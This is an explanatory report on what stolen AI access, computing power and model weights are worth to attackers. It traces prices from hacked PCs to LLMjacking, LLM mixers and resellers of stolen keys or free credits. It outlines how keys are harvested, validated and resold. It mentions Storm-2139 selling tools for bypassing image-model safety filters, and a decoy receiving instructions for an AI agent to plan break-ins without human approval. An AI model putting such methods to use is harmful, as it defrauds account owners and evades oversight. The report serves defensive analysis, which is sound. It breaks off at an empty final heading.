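# What stolen AI computing power and model weights are worth to an attacker

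## What is stolen, and how ordinary hacked machines are priced

Thieves who target artificial intelligence (AI) steal one of three things: paid access to someone else's model, the computing power that models run on, or the model itself. They can then sell what they stole, use it, or ask the owner for money to limit the damage. Depending on which they choose, the same theft may be worth a lot or almost nothing, and the thief's gain may have little to do with the owner's loss.

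A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a set of files. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output improves. Anyone with the finished files and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the permission of the company that paid for the training. Running a model to produce answers is called inference and, unlike training, happens every time a user asks a question.

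Both jobs need graphics processors, or GPUs. Engineers designed these chips to draw images, but they also suit AI because they do thousands of small calculations at once. A company either owns GPUs or rents them by the hour from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. An attacker can therefore steal computing power by hijacking the machines directly, or by taking over a cloud account and renting new ones at the victim's expense.

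Most paying users' software sends text to the developer's servers, which hold the weights and GPUs, and gets text back. The developer bills by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. (A "session token" in computer security is unrelated; it is a kind of login credential.) To know whom to bill, the developer gives each customer an API (application programming interface) key, a secret string of characters that the customer's software sends with every request. Anyone else who has the key can use the service at its owner's expense. A thief with a stolen account password can do the same through a chat window.

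An owner who notices strange charges can cancel a stolen API key in minutes. Locking an intruder out of a cloud account is harder but usually possible, while no one can revoke a copied file of weights.

Unlike these assets, ordinary hacked personal computers have a long price history, which makes them a useful baseline. Criminals have sold them openly since at least 2009, and researchers have recorded the asking prices for about as long.

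### What a hacked PC is good for

In 2009 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, drew a chart for readers who could not see why anyone would break into a machine that held no bank details. The accompanying text, reposted on a forum as TechEnclave's *The Scrap Value of a Hacked PC*, lists the uses by category. A criminal can use the PC to host illegal or fraudulent websites, or for what Krebs called grunt work: relaying spam, helping to flood websites with traffic, faking clicks on advertisements, or relaying the criminal's own connection so that it appears to come from an innocent household. The rest of the chart covers what the owner has left on the machine, such as e-mail contacts, passwords for shops and auction sites, a login to an employer's network, licence keys for games, and card numbers. Krebs on Security's *The Scrap Value of a Hacked PC, Revisited* (2012) updated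 the chart, adding ransomware, which locks a machine until the owner pays, and the hijacking of people's reputations on social networks. By then, for every part of a hacked computer that Krebs knew to have resale value, he had found an underground service that sold it.

Some of these services simply rented out hacked PCs. Krebs on Security (2011) described booking sites where a criminal could hire one purely to hide behind its internet address.

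The chart mixes two sources of value. A later survey of the criminal economy, *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, distinguished a machine's technical resources (bandwidth, storage, processor time, an internet address) from the data that only that machine holds. One PC's bandwidth is as good as another's, but the value of passwords varies from owner to owner, and somebody has to look through them to find out what they are worth.

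Krebs on Security (2013) observed that people who run botnets, large networks of hacked machines under one person's control, "chronically undervalue the computers at their disposal". Spammers, for example, ignore the saved passwords, and bank thieves ignore nearly everything except the banking logins. Botnet owners who did try to earn something from the rest mostly sold access to the raw logs, huge text files of whatever the malware had recorded, and left the buyers to search through them. By mid-2013 this was changing, because ready-made shop templates had made it easy to put every sort of credential on sale at once.

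Thomas and colleagues point out that getting all the value out of a machine takes a range of specialised skills that hardly any single criminal has, so leaving some of it unused can be rational rather than careless. A criminal can also reduce the waste by selling the machine on. *Hacked Government and Corporate PCs for Sale*, a 2009 news report on research by the security firm Finjan, describes an example. The first criminal installs fake security software and steals a card number, then sells the PC to a second, who waits to capture e-mail and bank logins before selling it to a third, who uses it to send spam.

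Some stolen data is apparently given away rather than sold. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, gathered 245 dumps of stolen data posted on hacking forums and chat channels, apparently for free. The dumps covered 1.8 million victim files from 14 malware networks. The researchers could only guess at the motive. The thieves may have wanted other criminals to exploit the same victims, making the original theft harder to trace, or they may have been advertising their work with samples. A rival may also have leaked the data to hurt them. A stolen asset can be worth very little to the person holding it even when it is valuable to someone else.

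### Prices, then and now

Finjan studied a trading platform called Golden Cash, where criminals bought and sold infected PCs in batches of 1,000. According to *Hacked Government and Corporate PCs for Sale*, a batch cost $5 for machines in the Far East and up to $100 for machines in Australia, or half a cent to ten cents per computer. The infected PCs included government and corporate machines as well as home computers.

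Prices from 2011 are of the same order of magnitude. Thomas and colleagues reproduce them from a study of "pay-per-install" services, whose customers pay to have their malicious program installed on machines that somebody else has already broken into. A thousand PCs in the United States or Britain cost $100 to $180, a thousand in the rest of Europe $20 to $160, and a thousand anywhere else less than $10. Prices varied by region because of what buyers hoped to steal: a program that captures card details earns more where people have more to spend.

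These figures are old, and the trade has since shifted from control of hacked machines to login data stolen from them. *Inside Russian Market* (2025), by Rapid7, a security company that monitors criminal forums, describes this shift at one marketplace. Russian Market opened in 2020 selling remote control of hacked computers and stopped offering it in January 2024. It now mainly sells login logs. Each log is a package of saved passwords, browser cookies and form entries that malware has copied from one victim's machine. The site still calls these packages "bots", although the buyer gets no control over any computer. In the first half of 2025, sellers listed about 30,000 a month, typically at around $10 each.

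Genesis Market, a competitor that the FBI seized in April 2023, had charged a little less. Nurmi and colleagues collected half a million of its listings between 2019 and 2022 and found a median price of $5, with 91% of prices between $1 and $20. The price included use of a browser that imitated the victim's own. The researchers also studied a second site that sold accounts individually, where the median was $7. So a single account could fetch more than everything on a victim's machine, which fits Krebs's description of sellers who leave the sorting to others.

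Stolen logins can be worth selling even at Genesis's median price of five dollars per victim, because the thief's costs are also low. Nurmi and colleagues report that RedLine, a popular password-stealing program, rented for $125 to $200 a month in 2022. At five dollars per victim, a thief could cover a month's rent by selling the logins of 25 to 40 victims, not counting the cost of infecting them or the market's cut.

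Prices in 2026 look much the same. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, lists a single log at $5 to $50 and reports that a log less than 48 hours old can cost several times as much as an older one because the passwords still work. The index doesn't list a price for infected PCs in bulk. The nearest thing to a current price for their computing power is the price of hiring a traffic-flooding attack, which starts at $20.

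Access to a company's network is a different kind of product. Sellers, known in the security industry as initial access brokers, break in and then sell the access to someone else, very often a ransomware gang. Published average prices differ widely. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price of $113,275 across five forums in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. But The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites figures from the research firm Darkweb IQ in which the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

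The six-figure average is a poor guide to the going rate. Rapid7 had added two forums, DarkForums and RAMP, to its sample since the previous year, and says that DarkForums pushed the numbers up by a very large margin. RAMP was nearly as busy, but its average was almost $6,400. If the overall figure is a plain average over all 530 sale threads, asking prices in the 221 DarkForums threads must have averaged well over $200,000, probably because a few sellers named enormous sums. There is no evidence that anyone paid them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reported that 39% of offers in Rapid7's survey the year before fell between $500 and $1,000. SOCRadar puts most listings in the low thousands, with administrator rights at a large enterprise reaching five or six figures. A few hundred to a few thousand dollars is a reasonable estimate for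 access to an ordinary company. Much higher prices are rare and poorly documented.

| What the buyer gets | Period | Price for one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected PC, in batches of 1,000 | 2009 | $0.005 to $0.10 | *Hacked Government and Corporate PCs for Sale* |
| Infected PC in the US or UK, in batches of 1,000 | 2011 | $0.10 to $0.18 | Thomas and colleagues |
| One victim's logins, Genesis Market | 2019–2022 | $5 (median) | Nurmi and colleagues |
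| One victim's logins, Russian Market | first half of 2025 | about $10 | Rapid7 |
| One victim's logins, various markets | 2026 | $5 to $50 | SOCRadar |
| Way into a company network, RAMP | second half of 2025 | almost $6,400 (average asked) | Rapid7 |
| Way into a company network | 2026 | $439 (average) | The Record |

### What the victims lose

These are all prices that attackers ask or pay, and they are a poor guide to the harm. In September 2016, a flood of junk traffic knocked Krebs's website offline for nearly four days. It came from about 24,000 hacked household devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders. They were a small part of Mirai, a botnet that had taken over more than 600,000 devices. According to one of Mirai's convicted creators, as reported by Krebs on Security (2018), the attacker had rented those 24,000 devices for a few hundred dollars.

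Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the attack cost the cameras' owners. They infected some of their own devices with a contained copy of Mirai, measured the extra electricity and internet traffic, and priced both. The total for the 24,000 devices came to about $324,000, or $13.50 each. If the attacker paid $300, that would be a little over one cent per device, roughly a thousandth of the owners' estimated loss.

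The $13.50 estimate is uncertain. The extra electricity cost almost nothing, so nearly all of the figure depends on assumptions about what additional traffic costs a household, and many households pay a flat monthly fee. The researchers conceded that the cost might never appear on a customer's bill, though they thought internet providers would pass it on eventually. Krebs suspected that the figure was high and put the likely loss at a few dollars per owner, if that. Even at one dollar per device, the owners would still have lost $24,000 in total, eighty times what our hypothetical attacker paid. These figures also exclude the cost of defending the target. Akamai, which had been shielding Krebs's site for free, gave up during the attack and later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars.

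The small loss per owner also helps the attacker go unnoticed. An owner who loses a few dollars, or nothing they can see, has no reason to look for an intruder, so the camera stays in the botnet. An unexplained bill for a month of GPU rental is much harder to overlook.

### Why ordinary machines are easy to sell

Logs and access to infected PCs sell at low prices and in high volume, partly because they are easy to deliver. The average log on Russian Market in early 2025 was 0.14 megabytes, smaller than a typical photograph, so a seller can deliver it instantly. Handing over control of an infected PC only requires installing the buyer's program.

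Ordinary hacked machines are also interchangeable, at least to the people selling them. Golden Cash priced them by the thousand and by country. A buyer who wants to send spam does not care which machines are in the batch, and a few dead ones hardly matter. Even logs, which differ a great deal in what they contain, cost about the same from every major seller on Russian Market in early 2025, which suggests that sellers do not check the contents very carefully. Buyers can search the site for logs that hold a password for a particular company's domain.

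Buyers who can test a purchase within minutes have less need to trust the seller. In 2012, Krebs found a vendor selling tools that checked whether stolen logins for Amazon, PayPal, Skype and dozens of other services still worked. Marketplaces supply much of the trust that buyers still need. Russian Market scores its vendors on volume and customer feedback, and SOCRadar says many marketplaces hold the buyer's money in escrow until the goods are verified.

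Hacked machines also have many possible buyers. Krebs's chart is in effect a list of them, and a seller who can't interest a bank thief can try a spammer. This broad demand makes the trade hard to shut down. SOCRadar reports that when police seize a marketplace, listings reappear elsewhere within weeks.

Some AI assets are already sold this way. Rapid7 notes that Acreed, a password-stealing program popular with Russian Market's sellers in 2025, collects login credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, all of which rent out GPUs. A $10 log may therefore contain an unnoticed login to an account that can run up thousands of dollars in computing charges.

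Access to company networks lacks these properties. Each network is different, and the price depends on how much control the intruder has and on the victim's revenue, which brokers look up online and may well get wrong. Few buyers other than extortionists can make much use of the access. Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of cheap access of limited practical use, which lowers the average price. According to The Record, the blockchain analysts at Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, equal to less than 2% of the roughly $820 million that victims paid to ransomware gangs.

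## How to calculate the value to an attacker

Access brokers receive a small share of what ransomware gangs earn because breaking in is only one step towards getting paid. An estimate of what a stolen asset is worth to the thief has to account for the later steps and the chance that the attempt earns nothing.

### From many victims to one stolen asset

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, offer a simple model to start from. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems that read and write text.) In slightly plainer words than theirs:

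value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

An attacker can therefore do better by earning more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less on preparation. The model helps to explain why criminals mostly attack popular software. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attacking it is rarely worth the work. The model also explains why ransomware attackers treat every victim alike, since finding out what each victim would pay most to protect has traditionally taken a lot of human labour.

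Carlini and colleagues adapted their formula from *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which multiplies the ransom by the expected number of victims who pay it, then subtracts the cost of the attacker's effort and the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) adds two details that also matter for AI assets. The criminals incur a cost to collect each ransom, and what victims will pay depends on more than what they could lose. Someone who values their files at $1,000 but doesn't trust the criminals to return them may be willing to pay nothing.

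The number of victims matters less in AI theft, where one company's cloud account or one model may be the whole prize. For a single asset, the calculation becomes:

V = p × (R + U + E) − I − M − J

- V is the expected value of the theft to the attacker, in dollars, before the attempt begins. It is the average result the attacker would get from making the same attempt many times.
- p is the chance that the theft succeeds, so that the attacker ends up with working access or a complete copy.
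- R is the resale value, what buyers will pay the attacker for the asset or for access to it.
- U is the use value, what the attacker saves or earns by using the asset.
- E is the extortion value, what the attacker can expect the victim to pay to avoid a loss.
- I is the cost of intrusion: tools, purchased logins and working time. The attacker pays it even if the theft fails.
- M is the expected cost of conversion into money, such as marketplace commissions, refunds and laundering, averaged over successful and failed attempts.
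- J is the expected punishment: the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost the attacker.

R, U and E are also averages, calculated as if the theft has succeeded. A one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 ransom makes E $5,000. The three values should include only income that the attacker could collect together, because some ways of profiting interfere with others. For instance, the attacker can't both use an hour of GPU time and sell it.

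The value of an attack depends heavily on its chance of success. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) put the cost of a ransomware attack at $4,200. If every attack succeeded in breaching its target and 56% of victims paid, a gang would break even by demanding $7,500. Including failed attacks raises the paper's break-even ransom to about $13,889, which implies that about 30% of attempts end in payment.

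Attackers also lose part of the proceeds to converting them into money and sharing them with others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ten-person ransomware gangs that each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% success rate and an average payout of $165,000 per success. Each gang therefore takes in $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member. After other costs and the cut for the operator who supplies the ransomware (about 20% of each ransom), each member keeps perhaps $150,000. This calculation was a check on whether the model's assumptions were plausible. That income would be very good for a Russian security professional and unexceptional for one in Western Europe or the United States. The model puts the harm from each successful attack at $800,000, almost five times the payout.

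All of this assumes an attacker who wants money. Carlini and colleagues explicitly exclude spies, saboteurs and people who hack out of curiosity or conviction. For a government that wants a rival's model, U can still be a dollar figure (the most the government would pay to get the same capability another way), but the government may have a far larger budget than any criminal and may not care about R or E at all.

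### Four figures that are easy to confuse

Four different figures may be involved in an AI theft, but reports usually give one large number, which readers tend to take for the thief's profit. An invented example shows how much the figures can differ.

Suppose a thief steals a company's API key and sells it to an LLM mixer, a service that pools stolen model access and resells it to subscribers. Over a weekend, the subscribers run 10 billion tokens through the key before the company cancels it. The model's developer charges $10 per million tokens, so the company's bill is $100,000. Most of the subscribers want help with routine programming, which an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) could do equally well on rented machines for $1 per million tokens. At that price, replacing the stolen access would cost $10,000. The thief had advertised the key on a forum for $2,000,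 but the mixer's owner couldn't know how long it would last and negotiated the price down to $1,200. After paying the forum a $120 commission and spending $80 to convert the cryptocurrency into cash, the thief was left with $1,000.

| Figure | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bill at list price | Everything consumed, at the developer's published rates | $100,000 |
| Replacement cost | Getting the same capability by another route | $10,000 |
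| Asking price | What the seller hopes for | $2,000 |
| Money received | What the seller keeps after the sale | $1,000 |

The victim's $100,000 bill is a hundred times what the thief received, and the thief's expected value before the attempt was lower still. Suppose one attempt in four yields a key that sells, each attempt costs $150 in tools and time, and the risk of arrest is equivalent to a cost of $20 per attempt. Then p is 0.25, R is the $1,200 sale price, and U and E are zero. The thief pays the $200 conversion cost in only a quarter of attempts, so M is $50. V is therefore $300 − $150 − $50 − $20, or $80.

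A real case shows a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes research on LLMjacking by Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's model access or machines to run AI at their expense. One attacker supplied stolen API keys to an LLM mixer called Jet Night and made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million in tokens. Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, or 67 cents per subscriber for every eight hours. It would need 1.5 million subscribers to take in $1 million in that time. With 10,000 subscribers, it would have taken in about $6,700, and the supplier of the keys presumably got only part of that.

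Much of the rest of the million dollars was probably for usage that nobody would have bought at full price, and none of it went to another criminal. People on an unlimited plan have no reason to ration their requests, while the victim's account is charged for every token.

Even the bill is often an estimate. *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek*, by the cloud security company Sysdig, puts the cost of one operation at almost $50,000 over four and a half days. Sysdig multiplied the number of tokens by the midpoint between two list prices, one for text sent to the model and a higher one for text it produces. Claude 3 Opus, an expensive Anthropic model of the time, accounted for $38,951.55 of the total, from 866 million tokens. Its list prices were $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. That part of the bill was closer to $13,000 if nearly all the tokens were input, and closer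 to $65,000 if nearly all were output.

Either the victim or the AI developer may bear the loss. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that victims have very little recourse to recover the charges. If the developer forgives the bill, it bears a smaller loss: the cost of running the model, plus any business that the stolen traffic crowded out.

Bank fraud offers a close parallel. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) follows a $9,000 theft from an American consumer's account. The thief sends the money to a "mule", a recruit who keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 onward in an irreversible transfer. When the fraud is discovered, the bank repays the customer and takes $9,000 back from the mule. The customer has lost nothing, and the thief's $8,100 gain has come from the mule. Mules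 are hard to recruit, and the paper cites an estimate of up to 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Bank thieves therefore face a high M. M is lower for sellers of AI access, because their customers pay them directly and nobody can take back answers that a model has already given.

Replacement cost limits what a buyer will sensibly pay. Legitimate providers charge $100 to $250 a month for a subscription comparable to Jet Night's, so few people would pay $300 for a stolen one that might stop working tomorrow, unless they could not get a legitimate one or wanted to stay anonymous. For weights, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is the replacement cost only for a buyer who would otherwise have to build an equal model from nothing. For a buyer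 who just wants good answers, the replacement cost is the price of a subscription.

A very low asking price suggests that the asset is hard to turn into money. Florêncio and Herley cite bank credentials with a face value of $10 million on offer for $500. A thief who could easily empty the accounts alone would not sell the logins for 5% of the money in them and leave the other 95% to the buyer.

### Computing power is a flow, weights are a stock

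Stolen computing power earns an attacker money by the hour, so the attacker loses income whenever a hijacked GPU sits idle and stops earning once the owner locks them out. The total income is the earnings per hour multiplied by the holding time, the period for which the attacker keeps control. For example, a server that earns $3 an hour brings in $720 over ten days, but only $72 if the owner notices and locks the attacker out after one day.

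The thief therefore has a reason to use everything at once, though heavy use also makes discovery more likely. The best pace depends on the asset. Cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, can earn no more per hour than the victim's chips allow, so the thief earns more by staying undetected for longer. An API key gives access to the developer's data centres, and the thief can use them as fast as the account's limits allow. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as observing fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day". In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had not been using.

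Weights are different because nobody can revoke the thief's copy. The thief can run the model next year, or sell it five times at $20,000 each for a total of $100,000, with almost no extra cost per sale. But every buyer also has a complete copy. If the second buyer posts the files publicly, sales stop at $40,000, because nobody pays for something they can download free. The thief can still run the model, so the leak destroys R but leaves most of U, at least until newer models make the stolen one obsolete.

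An API key combines features of both. Anyone can copy it, but it provides a flow of computing power, and each additional user runs up the victim's bill faster and brings discovery closer. Sellers therefore have to keep replacing dead keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims had revoked their keys. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of a Financial Times report, some sellers promise a free replacement if a buyer's account gets blocked. If accounts last ten days on average, a seller who guarantees a month of access needs three of them and has to cover the cost of stealing all three from one sale.

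### How far to trust the evidence

Most of the figures for stolen AI access come from companies that sell protection against it. Unit 42's article, for example, ends by describing several Palo Alto Networks products. Security companies have an incentive to publicise their most expensive cases, though that doesn't make the figures false, and incident responders see bills that nobody else sees. Google, Unit 42 and Okta, which sells login software, each mention a loss of nearly $1 million. These could be three incidents or one, and outsiders can't tell without the victims' names.

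The incidents that responders know about are also a poor sample. Okta lists three recent bills, of $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million, which average about $540,000. A company that loses $300 to a stolen key will probably cancel the key and tell no one. If 990 thefts cost their victims $500 each and another ten cost $500,000 each, the average loss is about $5,500, but an investigator who hears about only the ten largest will report an average of $500,000. Known incidents can also understate the average, because a thief who quietly uses spare capacity on a company's own GPUs generates no itemised bill and may never be counted.

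Decoy servers avoid that problem because researchers see everyone who connects, but they record attempts and don't measure income. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Over 84 days they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, mostly automated programs looking for servers and listing the models on them. The typical address sent two or three requests, but one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total, so a count of interactions mainly reflects the activity of a few busy scanners.

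These decoys had no real model behind them. The more elaborate ones could repeat a phrase or do simple sums, but a thief who wanted real work done would have found them useless and left. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a similar decoy that gives prepared answers and logs what the visitor was trying to do without doing it. They accept that anyone who gives it a problem with a checkable answer will recognize it as a decoy. Decoys may therefore count every scanner that connects but miss the most serious thieves.

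Decoys can still reveal what attackers intend. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy run by the security company Symantec that received more than 127,000 requests, mostly scouting and attempts to use stolen keys. The requests included a full set of instructions for an AI agent to plan break-ins and install cryptocurrency miners, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. This is good evidence that someone wanted to use stolen AI for crime. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so it couldn't show how much money the attacker would have made from them.

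Advertised prices are stated in money, but buyers may not have paid them. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale on an underground market. Posting an offer is free, and nobody enforces the contract. The goods also may not be what the seller claims. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims by unofficial resellers about which AI model their customers are getting, and Unit 42 warns that such services may pass requests to inferior models. The largest discount LB.ua mentions on a leading model is 97%, but the real discount is smaller if the buyer gets a cheaper model under the same name.

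The best measure of the gap between advertised and actual income comes from stolen payment cards. *Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues) analysed the leaked internal records of an online shop that had listed more than 19 million cards between 2015 and 2019. About 60% never sold. Nearly all the stock was data copied from magnetic stripes, and the stripe cards that did sell went for an average of 25% below the listed price. The shop then refunded 34% of its revenue from them, and suppliers received 55% of the proceeds from an average batch. After these deductions, a thief would have kept about 27 cents of each advertised dollar on the cards that sold, and nothing on the rest. Prices also fell with age, from a median of $18.48 for a new stripe card to $2.91 after 20 weeks.

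The card shop's records also showed loyalty discounts and refunds that an outsider copying prices from the website might not have seen. Outsiders compile current price lists for stolen AI access the same way. The card shop's ratios may not apply to API keys, which can stop working within hours, but they are a reason to treat an advertised price as a high estimate of what the thief receives.

Private deals could be an exception. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), an earlier paper by Herley and Florêncio, argues that cheats impose a kind of tax on every sale in an open criminal market. Skilled criminals avoid it by working in gangs with people they trust, which leaves the open market to newcomers and to goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money. If AI theft works the same way, the most valuable access may never be advertised.

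Any dollar value for the stolen weights of a leading closed model is an estimate from something like the formula above, with little or no sales history to check it against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had stolen weights would have no reason to announce it.

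## Selling stolen access to AI models

Stolen access to leading AI models is sold every day on Telegram, Discord and criminal forums, though there is no public record of anyone selling a leading model's stolen weights. Sellers publish their prices and compete on guarantees, and their customers' use appears on the victims' bills. Much of the trade can therefore be traced from the stolen key to the paying customer.

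### From free use to resale

Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024, after it caught attackers using stolen cloud logins to reach Anthropic's Claude models. It estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, a hypothetical figure that assumed the attacker used the models up to the cloud provider's limits. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that the potential cost had passed $100,000 a day by September. Some attackers wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people who were banned by the AI companies or lived in sanctioned countries.

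In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of sellers it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it expanded the lawsuit to name four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members of the network gathered Microsoft customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to reach image-generating AI services, and sold access together with tools for bypassing the safety filters. Many of the buyers wanted sexual images of celebrities. No legitimate service would make these, so the price of an ordinary subscription did not limit what those buyers might pay.

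A year later, a website called silver.inc offered a wider public access to more than 30 AI providers through a single gateway. Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe it in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and they set up decoys that looked like badly secured AI servers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Automated scanners first looked for servers that anyone could use without a password. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to silver.inc checked which models those servers offered and how good the answers were. The site sold access at 40% to 60% below official prices and took cryptocurrency or PayPal.

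Those 35,000 sessions are not a count of silver.inc's thefts, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. The best evidence of a business is the shop itself, but Cohen and Fogel give no figures for its customers or income. They call the operation the first publicly documented campaign of its kind with a complete commercial side, although Storm-2139 had sold stolen access well before it.

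Google's analysts saw the trade grow quickly in 2026. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told a press briefing that the group had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and now saw a real ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's Polish report, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

### How a key reaches a customer

The people who steal access often don't sell it to the public themselves. In one investigation, Google watched two groups work together, one breaking into company accounts and the other making money from them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

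The first group needs working keys and gets some from ordinary password-stealing malware. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) analysed a batch of stolen data that somebody posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Kirk's team at Okta found thousands of unexpired login sessions for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. If there were 60 keys, about one machine in a hundred had one. Someone who paid $10 for the data from each randomly chosen machine would then spend about $1,000 to find one key. This explains why thieves also search public code repositories and buy logins to company cloud accounts, where they can create new keys.

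Thieves check whether a key still works, which models it can access and what its spending limit is, because these determine its value. Help Net Security reports that one group in Google's investigations tested its stolen keys with tiny requests, and that another attacker watched the victim's billing page to track the charges. Some forum sellers include automatic checking software with the stolen logins, similar to the tools Krebs found for shop passwords in 2012.

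The tested key then goes to an LLM mixer. The mixer runs a gateway, a program that receives customers' requests, passes each one to the AI company under one of the stolen keys and sends back the answer. Customers get a separate key issued by the mixer, so they cannot copy or resell the stolen one, and the mixer can replace a stolen key that stops working without telling them. The gateway also counts how much each customer uses. Free programs called one-api and new-api already do all this for people with legitimate accounts, so running a mixer doesn't require much engineering. Unit 42 found that many of the Chinese-language resellers known as "transfer stations" run on one of the two. In some cases, a transfer station was serving customers with a key within minutes of a company accidentally exposing it.

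CrowdStrike, another security company, observed a mixer connecting a new account in May 2026. An attacker took over a cloud identity, gave it permission to use AI models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits took effect. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports CrowdStrike's view that many of the requests came from customers. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, as one would expect from many people doing different things. The attacker must therefore have had customers before connecting the account.

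### Stolen keys and free credits

Some sellers of cheap access use the free credits that AI and cloud companies give away to attract new users, rather than stealing access from paying customers. The best-known example is Poison Claude, which sells access to several of Anthropic's models. Its operators open many accounts with Amazon's cloud service, each with a $100 bonus, and spread customers' requests across them. Okta could see that the service had nearly 900 active users because the operators had made a configuration mistake.

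Start-ups can get larger amounts of free credit. Kirk notes that Google offers them up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000, and that a reseller called Ecomagent.in attributes its low prices to start-up credits. Free trials attract the same kind of abuse. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at one AI video company in a month, from 251 internet addresses.

Who bears the loss depends on the type of access being sold. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill when a mixer uses it, but when a reseller uses free credits, the company that gave them away pays for the computing and gains no real customer.

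| Seller | Source of its access | How this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft customers' stolen credentials | Microsoft's lawsuit |
| silver.inc | Other people's AI servers, used without permission | Cohen and Fogel's decoys |
| Jet Night | Stolen API keys | Google traced a supplier |
| newapi.pro | A company's hijacked AI account | Google's investigation |
| Poison Claude | $100 sign-up credits | Its own advertisements |
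| Ecomagent.in | Start-up credits | Its own claim |

Sellers have a reason to say they rely on free credits, since customers may be happier to exploit a promotion than to buy stolen goods. A low price doesn't prove that a seller uses stolen keys. Google's analysts believe Jet Night could make a profit at its prices only by using them, but free credits can also support very low prices, as Poison Claude's do. The stronger evidence against Jet Night is that Google found someone supplying it with stolen keys.

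### What buyers pay

Sellers advertise discounts of 40% to 97%, which are hard to compare because the starting price varies. Kirk's range of 70% to 90% is measured against standard subscriptions, so a $200 monthly plan would sell for $20 to $60. Google's highest figure, 97%, would bring the same plan down to $6. Unit 42 reproduces an advertisement with a similarly low price, 32.9 yuan (about $5) for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some sellers reach a low price by splitting an account. eSentire's *hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes one who rented "shared" access to ChatGPT Plus.

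Sellers also offer the accounts themselves, which buyers take over and use directly. Google found that the average advertised price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026, and that the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. SecurityBrief lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts in demand.

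The average price of stolen accounts can double because more of them belong to companies, even if no individual account costs more. Collier told the briefing in Warsaw that a private person's AI account sells for little on criminal forums, while a company's sells for much more. Suppose private accounts cost $10 and company accounts cost $100. If one account in ten belongs to a company, the average price is $19. If the share rises to three in ten, the average nearly doubles to $37, although neither price has changed. Google's figure may reflect stronger demand, a larger share of valuable accounts, or both.

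Kasada, a company that sells protection against automated attacks, has the most dramatic evidence of demand. On the criminal marketplaces it monitors, sales of paid AI accounts rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply hardly changed. This is possible only if almost all the earlier stock had gone unsold. The 640-fold increase may also be partly due to one or two large shops whose sales happened to become visible. Still, rising sales with flat supply would push prices up, and Google saw prices rise.

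### What $1 million of stolen use brings in

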